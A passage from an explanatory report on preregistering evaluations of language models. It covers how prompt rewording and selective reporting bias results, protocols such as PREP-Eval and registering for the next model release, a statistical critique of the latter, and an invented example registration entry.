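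Her catalogue of free choices runs from the selection of a model to the reporting of results. These are some of the choices that matter most for rewording:

| Free choice | How it can bias a finding |
|---|---|
| Prompt wording | The tester rephrases until the expected result appears |
| Examples in the prompt | The tester picks examples that lead the model towards the expected reply |
| Reading of replies | The tester changes the scoring rules after seeing which replies they reject |
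| Refusals | The tester retries, drops or counts them, depending on which helps the hypothesis |
| Models reported | The tester leaves out models that didn't show the effect |

Vaccaro simulated experiments on anchoring to show how far such choices can move a result. Anchoring is people's tendency to shift their estimates towards an arbitrary number they have seen. The usual anchoring index divides the difference between two groups' estimates by the difference between the numbers they saw first. If one group sees 100 and guesses 60, and another sees 50 and guesses 40, the index is 20 / 50, or 0.4. People typically score between 0.3 and 0.6.

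The simulation combined nine models, three system prompts, three anchor distances, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers, producing 2,430 versions of the experiment. The index ranged from below 0, where estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1. A researcher could therefore report human-like anchoring, no anchoring or the reverse. The researcher could also present three models that happened to agree as a robustness check, without mentioning the other six.

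The simulation shows less about wording than the number of versions suggests. A few unusual versions can set both ends of the range, and most of the choices concern something other than wording. If one model shows anchoring and another doesn't, the models really do differ, and the researcher misleads readers only by reporting one result and hiding the other. Vaccaro presents the simulation as an illustration and draws no conclusion about whether models show anchoring.

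Her registration template requires the full text of every prompt, because a summary would hide small changes that can affect the result. It also requires the exact model version, the settings, the rules for handling refusals and, if a second model does the scoring, that model's prompt. Researchers who plan to test several wordings must list them all beforehand and report them all afterwards.

The template also includes questions about how many prompts the researcher tried while piloting and on which models. Trying fifteen prompts isn't misconduct, but a reader should trust the fifteenth less if the researcher chose it because it gave the expected result. Publishing the code lets others rerun the final prompt, but it doesn't reveal the fourteen that the researcher abandoned.

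### Registering the whole evaluation

A broader proposal comes from Carro, Burnell and colleagues (2026), in *PREP-Eval*, who set out a protocol for planning, running and reporting any AI evaluation. It has six phases:

| Phase | What the evaluators do |
|---|---|
| 1. Goals and objectives | State the purpose of the evaluation, its target and the criteria for success |
| 2. Evaluation design | Choose and justify the methods and the analysis |
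| 3. Project plan | Write the plan and register it (step 3.2) |
| 4. Data collection | Run pilots, adjust the protocol and collect the full data |
| 5. Data analysis | Explore the data, carry out the planned analysis and check it |
| 6. Conclusions and review | Draw conclusions and file a final report that explains any deviations (step 6.4) |

Registration comes after the design but before the pilots, so an evaluator may still find a confusing prompt in phase 4 and change it. In Vaccaro's template, by contrast, researchers have usually piloted the wording before they register it. Registering earlier lets readers compare the first plan with the final wording, but the registered wording may not be the one that produced the published score.

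Carro and colleagues accept deviations if evaluators document them and can explain them clearly. This is a weak standard for wording, because an evaluator can explain almost any rewrite, even one that gives away the method, by saying that the model misunderstood the question. The explanation is more convincing if the evaluator made the change during a pilot on separate items, or specified in advance the circumstances that would justify it.

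They applied the protocol to five existing studies, which they fitted to its phases afterwards, and to one hypothetical case. This shows that the protocol can describe different kinds of evaluation, but not that it reduces bias.

For *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), a study of how test conditions affect models' safety scores, the researchers registered their hypotheses and scoring rules, then published a log of changes, including a different statistical method for the main analysis. They had also registered a second phase with fresh data, but disclosed that they reused items from the first, so readers know that the second phase isn't an independent check.

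The glossary of the July 2026 guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls preregistration best practice for AI evaluations, but it appears to be rare. *PRML: Tamper-Evident Pre-Commitment for AI Evaluation Claims*, a funding proposal, reports that a project called Evaluation Cards looked for preregistration information on 635 benchmarks and found it for none of them. The proposal is for a registration tool, so its author has a reason to emphasize this result. Some evaluators may also have registered plans that the project didn't record.

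### Running the plan on a model that doesn't exist yet

Registering a plan doesn't prove that nobody ran the experiment beforehand. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes a way to address this. Researchers develop their prompts on current models, then register the full procedure and the rules for which future models are eligible. They run the confirmatory experiment on the first eligible model released afterwards. Nobody can have tuned a prompt on that model before registering, because it wasn't available.

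The protocol is meant to prevent p-hacking, which is adjusting an experiment until it gives the desired result. It relies on the idea that a prompt that pushes one model towards that result will often not push the next model towards it. Thomas and colleagues tested this on two tasks where they knew the true value.

In the first task, models judged whether a person or an AI had written each of 100 scientific peer reviews. The reviews dated from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, so AI had presumably written none of them. In the second, models read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. Calorie records showed that the second day was lower about half the time. A dishonest researcher might want to use the first task to show that many reviewers use AI, or the second to show that a diet programme introduced between the two days had worked.

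They tried 11 configurations on 20 models from four developers. Some configurations changed the wording, for instance by suggesting that polished prose was a sign of AI or by calling the diet programme promising. Others changed the randomness of the replies or gave the model ten items at once. They counted a result as manipulated if a model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or chose the second day in at least 53% of the diary pairs. Then they checked whether the same configuration met the threshold on the next model with usable replies.

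| Task | True value | Threshold | Results past the threshold | Failed to carry over | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 0% | 3% | 23 | 17 (73.9%) | 54–88% |
| Food diaries | 50% | 53% | 44 | 32 (72.7%) | 58–84% |

Thomas and colleagues also followed their own protocol. They registered it on March 25, 2026, and the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out six days later. Seven configurations had passed the thresholds on GPT-5.4, the latest model before registration, and six of them failed them on Grok. This agrees with the earlier results but adds little precision, because all seven comparisons involve the same two models.

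### What a threshold of 3 points can show

Both thresholds are 3 percentage points above the true value, but they mean different things. A model that chose between the two days at random in each of the 100 pairs would pick the second day at least 53 times about 31% of the time. The result must reach 59% to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Two of the 44 diary results reached 59%, both from Gemini 3.1 Pro and both based on fewer than 100 usable replies.

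Many of the "manipulated" diary results may therefore be luck. Even the neutral prompt passed the threshold on several models, and about a quarter of all the usable diary results were past 53%. If a prompt's passing on one model had no bearing on whether it passed on the next, about three-quarters of those results would fail to carry over, which is close to the 72.7% that Thomas and colleagues found. That figure shows that a second model usually doesn't repeat a small shift. It is much weaker evidence that the protocol stops a prompt that really does push models towards an answer.

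The peer reviews are more informative in this respect. Every "AI" label on them is presumably a mistake, so a coin toss isn't the right comparison. Only about one in eight usable results passed the 3% threshold, but about one in four of those that passed did so again on the next model, so some configurations evidently have an effect that lasts from one model to another. For example, results from giving models ten reviews at once passed the threshold on three models in a row. But ten of the 23 results were exactly 3%, and few readers would take three reviews in 100 as proof of widespread AI use.

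Thomas and colleagues chose the low threshold for the diaries to detect small shifts in a small sample. They also varied both thresholds and found that most results still failed to carry over unless the threshold was very small. A test with thousands of pairs would be better evidence, because a shift of 3 points would then be hard to attribute to chance.

The researchers also checked whether the protocol could still detect real effects, since one that blocked every result would be useless. They resampled the diaries so that the second day was lower in 55% to 95% of the pairs. The next model detected the effect about as often as the original model did on a new sample. For someone registering on a random day during the study period, the median wait for the next eligible model was about ten days.

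Waiting for a newer model without registering would give much less protection. Four of the six models released after the registration had at least one configuration that passed a threshold, and a researcher free to search could have found it.

The protocol suits general claims about rewording, such as the claim that adding "first" to a question about beliefs helps models answer it. A tester who needs a score for a model already on the market needs held-out items instead, because the next model's score doesn't describe the old one.

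### Exploring before registering

Testers can't register a usable wording until they have found one, and they often find it by watching models fail. Søgaard and colleagues raise a related worry, that rewarding preregistered work would push researchers away from open-ended exploration. Neither point justifies leaving the final wording open, because testers can explore as much as necessary on pilot items, register the wording that results, and then run it on new items.

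Two of the proposals let researchers register some decisions after work has begun. Hullman and her colleagues split the registration of prediction studies into two parts. Researchers specify the problem, data and measures before training a model, and the method after training but before opening the test data. An evaluator could likewise register the construct and scoring rules first, and add the prompt after the pilot.

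Vaccaro's template allows rules of the form "if this happens in the pilot, we will do that". In her example, researchers add a fixed amount of context if accuracy is below 20% and switch to harder items if it is above 90%. Such rules let researchers adapt the test without letting them invent a reason for the change afterwards.

A dishonest tester can still try fifty prompts, register the best one and claim to have tried two. Vaccaro concedes this but argues that a dated record makes the lie riskier. Running the registered wording on new items gives more protection.

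### When the registered wording fails on a new model

A prompt developed on current models may work badly on the next one. In the study by Thomas and colleagues, for example, Gemini 3 Pro Preview gave no usable results on either task, and Gemini 3.5 Flash gave none on the food diaries. Most of the single-item prompts limited replies to 512 tokens, which may have cut off replies from models that reason at length.

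The researchers had planned for invalid replies. After each one, they reran the prompt once with the same settings, and they dropped the item if the second reply was also invalid. If more than half of a model's replies were invalid, they discarded its results and moved to the next eligible model. Switching models works for a study that can use any new model, but not for an evaluation of Gemini 3.5 Flash itself. The procedure also detects only unusable replies, so a model that misread the question but chose a valid label would pass.

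A registration can specify one change and the conditions for making it. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) did this for its hardware. Its plan fixed the prompts and allowed one change of graphics card and driver before the first run of the replication. The researchers made that change, and the plan required them to stop if the card or driver changed again. They also fixed a main scoring method that accepts a wider range of replies, and reported results from a stricter one beside it. A rule for rewording could similarly permit one change before a deadline and require two published scores.

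A preregistration should also include a rule for correcting errors in the scoring program. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, a programming error created a false gap of 48 percentage points in factual recall scores, which the researchers found by reading the replies beside their scores. Researchers should correct such errors even when the program was part of the plan, and the safest rule is to correct them for all models and wordings at once, whichever way the scores move.

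### Secrecy and validity

Publishing a plan that contains every prompt can also lead to training-data contamination. Registration websites partly solve this by letting researchers keep plans private. According to *Preregistering NLP research*, the Open Science Framework allows this for up to four years, and AsPredicted allows it indefinitely.

The tester can also publish a hash, a short code that a program calculates from a file. Changing one word in the file would change the code, so the tester can later show the file to an auditor and prove it is the original. But a hash doesn't show how many other plans exist. Someone could register ten private plans and reveal only the one that succeeded. Thomas and colleagues point out that AsPredicted blocks near-duplicate plans and the Open Science Framework makes every plan public eventually. For a test with secret items, the tester can publish the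 template, the scoring rules and the permitted changes immediately, and keep only the items private.

Preregistering a bad test doesn't make it valid. If a tester registers the wording "First subtract whatever goes unused, then multiply by the number of days", the model still receives the plan for solving the problem. Hullman gives an example of how much can depend on the definition of the task. A model that predicts whether a social media post will get at least ten re-posts can be almost 100% accurate, mostly because few posts get that many. On the same data, a model that predicts the number of re-posts explains only about 35% of the variation. Registering either task in advance wouldn't make it a good measure of whether anyone can predict popularity.

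Scoring can also go wrong when the criteria are fixed. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026) used locked registrations to test whether models could reason under unfamiliar laws of physics. Judge models that were reliable in one world were not necessarily reliable in another. The registration could show that nobody had altered the criteria to suit the results, but researchers still had to check the judges' verdicts.

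Preregistration can make testers state the construct they mean to measure, and name the items that would show whether the new wording gives a hint, before they have a good score to defend.

### A registration entry for one rewording

The following invented entry is for a test of problems like the one about the two bakers. The tester suspects that models mistake a group's total for each member's output.

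| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Construct | Planning and carrying out arithmetic in several steps. Resolving an ambiguous quantity is an access skill. |
| Original wording | The problem, followed by "Give the final answer in digits." |
| Trigger | On 100 pilot items, at least 10 of a model's answers match the "each member" reading (784 for the bakers). Two readers who have seen no replies also judge most of the items ambiguous. |
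| Permitted change | Add one sentence before the problem: "Treat quantities as totals for the whole group unless the problem says otherwise." No other change, and no second attempt. |
| Models | If any model meets the trigger, every model gets both wordings. |
| Final items | 200 new ambiguous problems |
| Control items | 200 problems that say "each", so that the larger answer is right, and 200 that were already clear |
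| Test for a clarification | Scores rise on the ambiguous problems. On both sets of controls, the 90% interval for the change lies within 5 points of zero. |
| Reporting | Both scores for every model and every set of items, whatever the result, and the number of wordings tried in the pilot |
| Deviations | The tester may correct scoring errors for all replies at once. Any other change requires new items, and the report labels it exploratory. |

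A low score alone doesn't trigger a change to the prompt. A model could fail half the pilot items through bad arithmetic without meeting the trigger, because its wrong answers wouldn't match the suspected misreading. The two readers provide evidence that doesn't come from the model. If they find the problems clear, the tester leaves the prompt alone, even if many answers match the misreading, because the model may lack the skill to resolve the quantity.

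The test for a clarification uses an interval because a nonsignificant difference on a small set of controls could easily hide a harmful change. With 200 problems in each set, the interval can fall within 5 points if the sentence changes few of the answers.

Two possible results for one model show how the tester would use the entry:

| Items | Original wording | Added sentence, result A | Added sentence, result B |
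|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 62% | 78% | 78% |
| "Each" | 85% | 84% | 66% |
| Already clear | 90% | 91% | 90% |

If the intervals are narrow enough, result A meets the registered test, and the tester can describe the sentence as a clarification. Result B fails it, because the score on the "each" problems falls by 19 points. Either way, the tester publishes both 62% and 78%, along with the controls. After result B, the tester may write a better sentence, but has to try it on new problems.
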